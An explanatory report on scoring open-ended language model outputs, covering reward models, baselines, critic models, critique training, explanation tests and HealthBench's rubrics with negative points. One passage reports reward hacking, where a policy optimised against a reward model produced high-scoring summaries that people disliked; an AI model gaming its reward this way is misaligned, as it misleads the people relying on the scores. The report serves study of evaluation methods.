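# Scoring Open-Ended Language Model Outputs with Critic Models and User Ratings, and Weighting Negative Feedback

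## What are open-ended outputs, and how does a judgement of one become a reward?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to its probability. Developers improve the model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring text more likely. Arithmetic is easy to score because a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the right one. Code can't score a summary, an explanation or a piece of advice this way, because these are open-ended outputs, which can be good in many different ways and have no single correct form. Either the people who use the model or a critic model, which is any model that assesses another model's output, must judge them.

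Open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of real language model use, according to a 2025 estimate by Chatterji and colleagues cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models without human feedback.

### Two summaries of one notice

Suppose a town library puts up this notice:

> The main reading room will close from 3 March to 14 April while workers replace the heating. The children's room will stay open on weekdays. Readers can return books at the town hall. The library will charge no late fees during the closure.

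A model might summarise it fluently:

> The library is getting new heating, so its main reading room will close from 3 March to 14 April. Families can still enjoy the children's room seven days a week, and anyone with books to return can drop them at the town hall without worrying about late fees.

Or it might write something plainer:

> The main reading room is shut from 3 March to 14 April for heating work. The children's room is open on weekdays only. Readers can return books to the town hall. There are no late fees.

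The fluent summary contains one falsehood, and a family that trusts it and turns up on a Saturday will find the door locked. The plain summary is accurate but a little awkward. Neither is simply right or wrong, as an answer to 17 + 25 would be. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the general difficulty that an open-ended output can take several valid forms and still satisfy only some parts of a request. Before anyone can score the two summaries, someone has to decide how much a false detail should lower the score and how much good prose should raise it.

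People who give a single overall mark tend to settle that question without saying so, and often in favour of the prose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered people's overall scores. Refusing to answer lowered them most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark separate qualities on five-point scales. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of five models on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. (Newer models have since replaced these, so the human lead may be gone.) The same people still ranked the human summaries first overall, so fluency did not decide the ranking, but only the separate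 marks showed what each side was good at.

Asking people only about accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because they miss errors, and a phrase like "seven days a week" is easy to overlook. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used five language models to judge summaries that people had labelled faithful to their sources. All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% of these summaries in one dataset and in 40% in another. A human reviewer then checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences from four datasets and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. That sample is small and was chosen because the judges agreed.

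### From counting shared words to learning from comparisons

For years the usual shortcut was to have a person write one summary, the reference, and count how much of it the model's summary repeated. ROUGE, the standard measure of this kind, is the share of the reference's words, or short runs of words, that appear in the model's text. If the reference contains the sentence "The children's room stays open on weekdays", a model that writes "The children's room stays open on Sundays" matches six of the seven words despite being wrong. "Young readers can still come in, Monday to Friday" would be right but match none. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, lists paraphrase among the things that word-matching misses, and adds that these measures correlate especially poorly with human opinion after developers have heavily optimised a model to score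 well on them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, made an influential case for using a learned score. The team took Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries of their own. Paid labellers read pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one, producing a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to score the labellers' choice higher than the other summary.

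The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A second model, called the policy, wrote summaries. The reward model scored each one, and training made the policy more likely to produce text that scored well. A penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities kept the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate those authors, the figure was 43%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which explains some of the advantage, but after a correction for length, the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy were still preferred about 65% of the time.

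ROUGE did worse than the reward models. For two summaries from imitation-trained models, the one with the higher ROUGE score was the labellers' favourite about 57% of the time. For two from a feedback-trained model, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward models still picked the favourite 62% of the time. Another test generated batches of summaries and kept the highest-scoring one from each. As the batches grew, quality stopped rising sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

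When Stiennon and colleagues heavily optimised a policy against an early version of the reward model, it produced summaries that scored highly but that labellers disliked. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model did rather well at detecting false details. It scored a reference summary above a copy with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time, although a swapped role is a cruder error than a wrong opening day.

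Word-matching has since made a partial comeback. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested BLEU, an older measure from machine translation, on pairs of chatbot answers that real users had compared. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. Reference quality mattered a great deal, and agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model. So ROUGE probably did poorly in 2020 partly because each post had only one human-written reference, and those references were uneven in quality. But good references come from a strong model, and BLEU still can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a false one.

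A developer could also skip judging, train only on problems with checkable answers, and hope that the skill carries over to open-ended work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *Where and What to Reward?*. On a maths test, the model scored 79.8% after training on maths problems with an automatic answer-checker and 79.2% after training on chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the answer-checker run scored 29.9% and the reward-model run 61.2%. Another language model graded that test and may share some of the reward model's biases, but on a second conversation test, correcting for length and formatting barely narrowed the gap. Training for open-ended work therefore seems to need something that judges the whole text.

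### Turning comparisons into a number

Judgements come in two forms. A pointwise score rates one output by itself, say from 1 to 7, and a pairwise comparison records which of two outputs is better. The two forms often disagree, so an output rated 6 may lose to one rated 5. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers and found that they conflicted in 58% of comparisons by people and 59.4% of comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo. These figures include cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the conflicts clustered on answers that were close in quality. People gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared two directly. The fluent library summary, for example, might earn a 6 alone and then lose to the plain one, because a rater who saw both would notice the conflict between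 "seven days a week" and "weekdays only".

Training needs one number per output, so developers have to convert comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ depends on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

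Suppose the reward model gives the plain summary 1.5 and the fluent one 0.4. The difference is 1.1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75. This amounts to a prediction that three in four labellers will prefer the plain summary. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.29 if the labeller picked the plain summary and 1.39 if the labeller picked the fluent one. Over thousands of comparisons, training moves the scores toward the values that best predict the labellers' choices.

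Only the differences between scores affect a reward model's predictions, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary until somebody sets it. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the summaries written by Reddit posters averaged 0. A negative reward does not by itself mean that an output is bad. On that scale, a score of −0.3 means a summary is a bit worse than what people typically wrote, and it may be perfectly usable.

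### Expected quality, baseline and advantage

Calling an output "below the expected quality" can mean at least three things in this field. The expected quality can be a written standard, such as the one Stiennon and colleagues used, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to somebody who cannot read the post. It can be a reference answer, such as the librarian's summary of the notice. Or it can be the baseline, which is the reward predicted during training for a particular prompt, based on what the policy usually receives on that prompt.

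A reference answer may fall short of the written standard. On a set of news articles, for example, the OpenAI labellers preferred the first three sentences of each article to the dataset's own reference summaries. The baseline measures only the policy's usual performance, so it rises as the policy improves, while the standard and the reference stay fixed.

In this report, "critic model" always means a model that assesses outputs. The word "critic" has a different meaning in "actor-critic" reinforcement learning, where the actor is the policy and the critic is a network that predicts the baseline. That network estimates how much reward is coming and does not judge the finished text. The OpenAI system had both a reward model that scored each summary and a separate network that predicted those scores.

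Subtracting the baseline $b$ from an output's reward $r$ gives its advantage, $A = r - b$. Training then changes the policy's weights, the internal numbers $\theta$ that determine its probabilities, according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction of change that makes $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way and makes $y$ less likely.

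Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the library notice, and the reward model gives the plain one 1.5, the fluent one 0.4, and the other two 1.0 and 0.7. The simplest baseline is the group's average, 0.9. The plain summary's advantage is +0.6 and the fluent one's is −0.5, so training makes the fluent summary's false sentence less likely. If the other two summaries had instead received −1.0 and −1.3, the average would be −0.1. The fluent summary's advantage would then be +0.5, and training would make "seven days a week" more likely, even though the summary's text and reward are the same.

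Lambert describes several ways to set the baseline. Proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI used in 2020, trains a network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt, as in the example, and also divides the advantage by the spread of those rewards. A baseline that does not depend on the output being scored makes training less noisy and doesn't change the average update. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore doesn't punish bad outputs harder, because the baseline drops by the same amount. To make bad judgements count for more, a developer has to treat them differently from good ones, for instance by multiplying negative advantages by a larger factor.

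### Reward and fitness

A reward changes a model's weights. Scores can also be used to choose between models whose weights stay fixed. Fitness is the running score used to decide whether to keep, promote or drop a whole model, prompt or version. Best-of-n selection, which Bansal and colleagues used, falls between these two uses. The model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, but the model's weights don't change.

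A bad mark has a different effect in each setting. If a labeller rejects the fluent summary during training, the update lowers the probability of that text and of text like it, and the policy may keep writing about libraries just as fluently but with the right opening days. If the library is running two versions of a summariser and comparing their average scores, the rejection counts against everything that version writes, including its good summaries. Fitness also has no baseline for each prompt unless somebody adds one, so a version that happened to receive long council minutes can lose to a version that received short notices, even if it is the better summariser.

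## How does a critic model score a summary or an explanation?

A good summary is faithful, meaning its source supports everything in it, and has coverage, meaning it includes what the reader needs. These aims conflict because each added detail could be wrong. "The library has announced some changes" is faithful to the notice but useless to readers because it omits what the changes are. The fluent summary covers all four of the notice's facts but gets one wrong.

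A critic model has to fold both qualities into one judgement. Four designs are common:

| Design | What it reads | What it returns | What it learns from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and one output | A number with no fixed limits | Human comparisons | Collecting the comparisons |
| Small reference-based scorer | Reference answer and one output | A number from 0 to 1 | Answers with ratings from 1 to 5 | A reference answer for every prompt |
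| Judge | Instructions, prompt, one or two outputs | A grade or a choice, often with reasons | Nothing beyond its general training | Running a large model for every judgement |
| Critique-first critic | Prompt and one or two outputs | A written critique, then a number or a choice | Comparisons and critiques | Writing a critique for every judgement |

### Critics that return only a number

A reward model takes little compute to run because it reads the notice and the summary once and generates no text. The human comparisons used to train it are expensive to collect. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's developers used a million of them.

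A plain comparison also leaves out how much better the winner was. Ye and colleagues used comparisons in which people had also marked the winner as slightly better, better or significantly better. They added a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{+} - r_{-} - m)}}$$

Here $r_{+}$ is the score of the preferred answer, $r_{-}$ is the score of the other one, and $m$ is the margin, which is larger when the labeller saw a bigger difference between them. With a margin of 1, the loss on the earlier pair of library summaries rises from 0.29 to 0.64, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. A false opening day can then count for more than an awkward sentence, if the labeller notices the error.

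In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the reward model they compared it with. PrefBERT reads a reference answer followed by the answer to be scored. The team trained it on 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings. They converted each rating $s$ to $(s-1)/4$, so that a 1 became 0 and a 4 became 0.75, and trained PrefBERT to minimise the squared difference between its output and that target. Unlike a reward model's scale, this one has a meaningful zero, which is the worst rating.

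*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft from the same project by Liang, Li and colleagues, includes a worked example. The prompt asked for 66 words supporting a petition to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. One answer took 688 words and objected that nobody can save a work of fiction, and a person rated it 1. Another made the appeal in 58 words and was rated 4. ROUGE scored the two almost the same, at 0.06 and 0.08. The larger reward model scored the bad answer higher, at 0.37 against 0.22. PrefBERT ranked them correctly, giving the bad answer 0.45 and the good one 0.82, but 0.45 corresponds to a rating of 2.8, which is high for an answer rated 1.

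The difference showed up again when Li and colleagues used each scorer as the reward for training a policy with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the two policies almost equally, giving PrefBERT's 3.98 out of 5 and the reward model's 3.99. Four of the researchers, rating answers without knowing which model had written them, gave PrefBERT's policy 3.36, the reward model's policy 2.55 and the untrained starting model 3.21. Training with the reward model led to answers averaging 710 words, against 258 with PrefBERT. The longer answers added about ten hours to the training run, so a small scorer can save more time by keeping answers short than by being small. The exact gap in the human ratings is uncertain because there were only four raters, all of them authors, but the difference in length is clear.

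PrefBERT's weakness is that it relies on a reference and doesn't read the prompt, so it would score a summary of the library notice without seeing the notice. If the librarian's reference summary had left out the children's room, nothing in PrefBERT's input would show that "seven days a week" was false. Someone also has to supply a reference for every prompt, which is much more practical for a fixed training set than for live requests from users.

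### A judge with written instructions

A judge needs no ratings or references, because the developer describes the task in a prompt. Li and colleagues had a GPT-4 judge reason about an answer and then grade it from 1 to 5 based on its factuality, relevance, clarity and organisation, conciseness, and completeness.

Suppose a judge with those instructions reads the notice and then scores each summary separately. It might write that the fluent summary is complete and pleasant to read but gives the wrong days for the children's room, and grade it 4. It might write that the plain summary is entirely accurate but flat in style, and grade it 4 as well. The judge's comments identify the error, but the scores don't reflect it. If a training run compared only these two summaries, both would have an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

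The developer can fix this case by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "any false statement limits the grade to 2". The fluent summary then gets a 2 and the plain one keeps its 4. A rubric is a set of explicit rules like this one, covering many criteria. Without a rubric, the judge may weigh prose against accuracy differently from one summary to the next.

Another option is to show the judge both summaries and ask which is better. This breaks the tie but takes more computation. A training run with 1,000 prompts and eight outputs per prompt needs 8,000 grades if each output is graded separately, but 28,000 judgements if every pair of outputs for the same prompt is compared. For each judgement, a large model has to read the texts and usually write out its reasons.

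### Writing the critique before the score

A judge model writes its score as text at the end of its output. A critic model can instead write a critique and pass it to a scoring layer, which has learned from human comparisons how much different criticisms should affect the score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a critic, Critic-RM, at Meta and described it in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*.

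The team started with pairs of answers that people had compared. An ordinary instruction-following model wrote several critiques of each answer and gave a score from 1 to 10 with each critique. The team kept a pair only if the answer people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then either merged the critiques of an answer into one or graded them so that the team could keep the best. The filtering matters because no person had written or checked the critiques, so the human preferences were the only outside evidence about which ones to trust.

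The training combined two losses, $\ell_c$ for writing critiques and $\ell_r$ for scoring answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\ell_c + (1 - \lambda(t))\,\ell_r$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 until the last pass through the data, so at first the model learns only to write critiques. During the last pass, $\lambda$ falls steadily and scoring makes up a growing share of the training objective. Training follows this order because a model benefits from many different critiques of the same answer, but a reward model trained on the same comparisons more than once tends to memorise them. To score a new answer, the trained critic first writes a critique, and the scoring layer then takes the answer and the critique together as input.

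For the fluent library summary, a critic of this kind might write:

> The dates, the book returns and the late fees match the notice. The summary says the children's room is open seven days a week, but the notice says weekdays, so a family could arrive on a Saturday and find it closed.

For the plain one it might write:

> All the main facts match the notice. "There are no late fees" leaves out that this applies only during the closure.

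If the scoring layer then gave 0.1 and 1.5, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that about 80% of labellers prefer the plain summary. Both critiques report a fault, so the layer needs to have learned to penalize a wrong opening day more than a missing qualification. The judge in the previous example had the same information but could give only one of five grades.

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and judges at picking the answer people preferred. But how much a critique helps depends heavily on which model wrote it. Ye and colleagues added critiques from six language models to the input of their reward models. The reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was 54.5% accurate on code and reasoning questions without critiques. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy to 75.0%, while critiques from a small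 Llama chat model lowered it to 43.1%. They estimated that one good critique was worth about 40 ordinary comparisons.

The same experiment also tested a model that had already gone through fine-tuning and preference training. Its accuracy on those questions was 90.3% without critiques, and critiques from all six models lowered it. A scorer that already does well may gain little from another model's critique, and a mistaken critique can lead it to change a correct score.

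### How a model learns to write useful critiques

Training models to write critiques of summaries goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team intended the critiques to help human graders rather than to serve as a reward. Labellers wrote critiques of model-written summaries, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the kingdom was inside a video game, and the revised summary included the game's name, *Minecraft*.

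To test the critic, the team asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They also gave model-written summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 for those who worked alone, and found at least one flaw in 78% of them compared with 54%.

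Labellers who see eight criticisms might agree with too many of them. The team checked for this with summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the labellers' criticisms valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had help, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others. Help mostly led labellers to find more minor flaws and missing content, and to a lesser extent more inaccuracies. For the library, such a critic would be more likely to point out a missing return address than a wrong opening day.

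Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could recognise a poor summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it, and the gap did not clearly close in larger models. This is a reason to let the scoring layer read the summary as well as the critique. A critic can also miss a flaw entirely. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback, conclude that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same kinds of errors as the writer.

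Imitation teaches a critic to produce text that looks like a human critique. A more direct test is whether the critique leads to a better text. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, turned this test into a reward, in a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization. For each original answer $y_0$ the critic writes four critiques. The model that wrote the answer then makes five revisions, $y_1$ to $y_5$, in response to each critique, and a judge compares every revision with the original. The critique's reward, which the team calls its utility, is

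$$CU = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} PS(y_j, y_0)$$

where $PS$ is 1 if the judge picks the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the original. The judge makes each comparison twice with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever text comes first.

The critique "the children's room is open on weekdays, not every day" has a utility of 0.9 if four of the five revisions correct the fluent summary and win, and the fifth only rewords it and ties. The critique "this could be clearer" may well be true, but it doesn't tell the writer what to change, so its revisions might produce two wins, one tie and two losses, for a utility of 0.5.

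On summaries, revisions based on critiques from an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a utility of 78.4 out of 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. This was only 0.8 points higher than when the writer revised with no critique. Training the critic raised the utility to 86.0. Training didn't help every critic, and with one 13-billion-parameter model the utility fell from 85.6 to 83.7.

Yu and colleagues also trained a rival critic to write critiques that a judge liked, ignoring the revisions that followed. It reached only 79.0 on summaries. In a human comparison across five kinds of task, people slightly preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques to the rival's (38% to 29.5%), and preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin (47.5% to 27%). The rival tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions. Critiques can therefore impress a reader without helping the writer,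 so training a critic on how good its critiques sound is a poor way to get critiques for revision.

But a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good either, since a writer may fix something the critique never mentioned. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for critics. The first is based on the critique alone, and the second only on whether the revision improved. For the third, a judge reads the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision, then decides whether the critique named a real weakness and whether that weakness improved. If a critique of the library summary complained about tone, and the writer happened to correct the opening days while responding to it, the third reward would give the critique little credit.

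### When the verdict is right and the critique is wrong

Many recent critics are generative reward models, which read two answers, write a critique comparing them and then pick one. Developers usually train them with a reward for picking the answer that people preferred. A critic that guesses will be right half the time, and whenever it is right, training reinforces whatever critique it wrote. A critic could choose the plain library summary because it is shorter and still get the full reward.

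Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, deal with this by rewarding the reasons as well as the pick. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a critique by a person. From these human critiques, a helper model learned to list the key points that a sound critique of any two answers should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the score for the critique is

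$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so a point that the critique gets wrong counts twice as much in the denominator as one it leaves out. For the two library summaries the key points might be that the fluent one gives the wrong days, that the plain one has all the facts, and that the fluent one reads better. A critique that makes only the first point scores 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. If it also claims that the plain summary omits the late fees, the second point becomes incorrect and the score drops to 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4.

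The critic gets a reward of −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for the wrong pick, and 1 plus a multiple of $q$ for the right pick. Good reasons add nothing to the reward when the pick is wrong, because otherwise a critic could be rewarded for sensible remarks while choosing badly.

The team tested a 12-billion-parameter critic on seven sets of human preferences. Training on the pick alone raised its average accuracy from 63.1% to 67.4%, and EnGRICH raised it to 70.3%. To measure the effect of the reward for reasons, the team removed it and kept the rest of the method. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques with human ones and counted a critique as unreliable if it agreed with half or fewer of the person's main arguments, a fairly lenient standard. Among correct picks, 25.8% came with unreliable critiques without the reward for reasons, compared with 17.1% with it.

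Policies also improved more when trained with better critics. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, a small policy scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 after training with the critic that learned from picks alone, and 21.4 after training with the EnGRICH critic. The helper model adds computation to the critic's training but isn't needed afterwards, and the finished critic takes about as long to run as the other critics.

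### Scoring an explanation by what it helps someone predict

An explanation needs to be correct and understandable to its reader. If it explains why a model did something, it also has to match the model's actual decision process. Researchers call this faithfulness, a term they also use for a summary's agreement with its source text.

Suppose a reader asks why the fluent summary included "seven days a week", and the model answers that it took "will stay open" to mean that the children's room would keep its normal hours. The answer is clear and plausible, and a judge could grade it on both qualities, but the judge can't tell whether it is true because it has no access to the real reason.

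The explanation does make a prediction, however. If the notice had said "will open on weekdays" instead of "will stay open on weekdays", the error should become rarer. This suggests a test called counterfactual simulatability, which asks whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model would do with a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out in two phases. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation in view. A simple score for the explanation is the difference in accuracy:

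$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct with explanation}) - P(\text{correct without it})$$

If a predictor is right on 60 of 100 changed questions without explanations and on 72 with them, the gain is 0.12. The predictor can be a person or a second language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. A positive gain shows that the explanation helps prediction, but not that it describes the model's internal process, because an inaccurate explanation can still improve predictions.

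*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mistakes that models make on ordinary prompts. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11. An investigating model suspected that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, so it changed them to "a" and "b". If the names didn't matter, the error should have stayed about as common, but it appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which supported the explanation.

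The team then used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools' output than with the transcript alone. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected them, so by this measure an accurate, relevant description can still fail as an explanation. One tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

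Each investigation cost roughly $1 to $2 with a leading model, because the investigator has to run 5 to 15 experiments and sample new answers for each. Checking 10,000 explanations would therefore cost $10,000 to $20,000. A cheaper investigator succeeded for less than a tenth of the price, which makes the method more practical as a source of training data than as a check on every output.

A language model used in place of a human predictor may ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which labels a text classifier would assign. On several datasets, the predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when they had only the names of the labels, with no examples or explanations. They were probably just classifying the texts themselves. For a set of medical biographies, two explanation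 methods both scored 0.712, although one explained the label "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

Replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1" stopped the predictors from solving the task directly, but an explanation could then score well just by revealing which name belonged to which code. The researchers wrote a dummy explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method in its category. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind as a baseline for real explanations to beat. They also recommend choosing more cases in which the classifier makes mistakes, because a predictor that works out the right answer in those cases will be wrong about what the classifier does.

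## How do checklists with negative points work?

A judge can notice the wrong opening day and still give both library summaries a 4, because with a single grade the judge has to decide how to weigh accuracy against prose. A rubric sets the weights in advance. The librarian might award 3 points for the closing dates, 3 for the children's room opening on weekdays, 2 for book returns and 2 for late fees, and subtract 5 for any false statement about opening times. The judge then only has to mark each item as met or not met. The plain summary earns all 10 points, while the fluent one earns 7, loses 5 for the wrong opening day and scores 2.

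The word "met" can be confusing for negative items. An answer meets a negative item when it contains the fault described, so it loses points for each negative item it meets and none for the rest.

### How HealthBench adds up its points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of this kind. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a UK government version of the test. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with more than 48,000 items in total. About 39% of the items concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover context, communication and following instructions.

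Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model marks one item at a time. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official scoring rule. If item $j$ of conversation $i$ is worth $w_{ij}$ points, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the conversation's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0, w_{ij})}$$

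The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1, but a bad answer can score below 0. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative average becomes 0.

Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone at 0.49. Unaided physicians probably scored low partly because many checklist items test completeness, and a busy doctor's short reply leaves most of these unmet. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a related test called HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for response length before averaging them.

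Later in 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 67.2% for GPT-5 with thinking and 32.0% for the older GPT-4o. Scores are hard to compare across sources. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 in the original tests but about 0.51 when Inspect Evals reran 250 conversations with a cheaper judge. OpenAI still uses HealthBench for its newest models. According to a change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised that model's HealthBench values because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

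### What one large penalty does

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It subtracts 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

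Suppose one answer covers everything except the doctor but invents a clinical detail. It has 18 of the 22 positive points and one large penalty. A second answer explains only why she needs insulin, and invents the same detail. The scores depend on how much the invention costs:

| Points for inventing a detail | Fuller answer | Thin answer | Thin answer, clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
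| −2 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −8 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0 |

The size of the penalty determines how much an error counts relative to an omission. A third answer covers only the reason for insulin and the fear of needles, but invents nothing, and scores 11/22, or 0.50. It beats the fuller answer if the penalty is 8, but loses by a wide margin if the penalty is 2.

HealthBench sometimes counts the same failure twice. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show a rubric for grading answers to a clinician whose patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and subtracts 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also awards 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose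 of clotting factor. The answer they tested mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored −3/25, or −0.12. An opening line telling the clinician to call for help would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68.

An answer that also left out the fluids would score −0.40. The official rule keeps the difference between −0.12 and −0.40, but Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score at zero before averaging, so both answers score zero. Clipping also raises the average of a model that is usually good and occasionally terrible. If a model scores 0.68 on one conversation and −0.40 on another, its average is 0.14 under the official rule and 0.34 if each score is clipped first.

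Clipping only the average hides less, but it still hides how far below zero the average fell. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI's chart gives GPT-4o exactly 0.0, which could mean an average just below zero or one far below it.

Clipping matters more in training. If a policy generates four answers to a prompt and all score below zero, clipping gives each a reward of 0, so the policy can't learn which was least harmful.

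Other rubrics set different penalties. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, subtracts 6 points for a fabricated citation but awards only 5 for getting both the direction and size of a treatment's effect right. One fabricated citation would lower the score of an otherwise perfect 12-point answer from 1 to 0.5. The test cites HealthBench for its formula but clips each answer's score at zero, so an answer with fewer than 6 positive points loses less than the full penalty for a fabricated citation.

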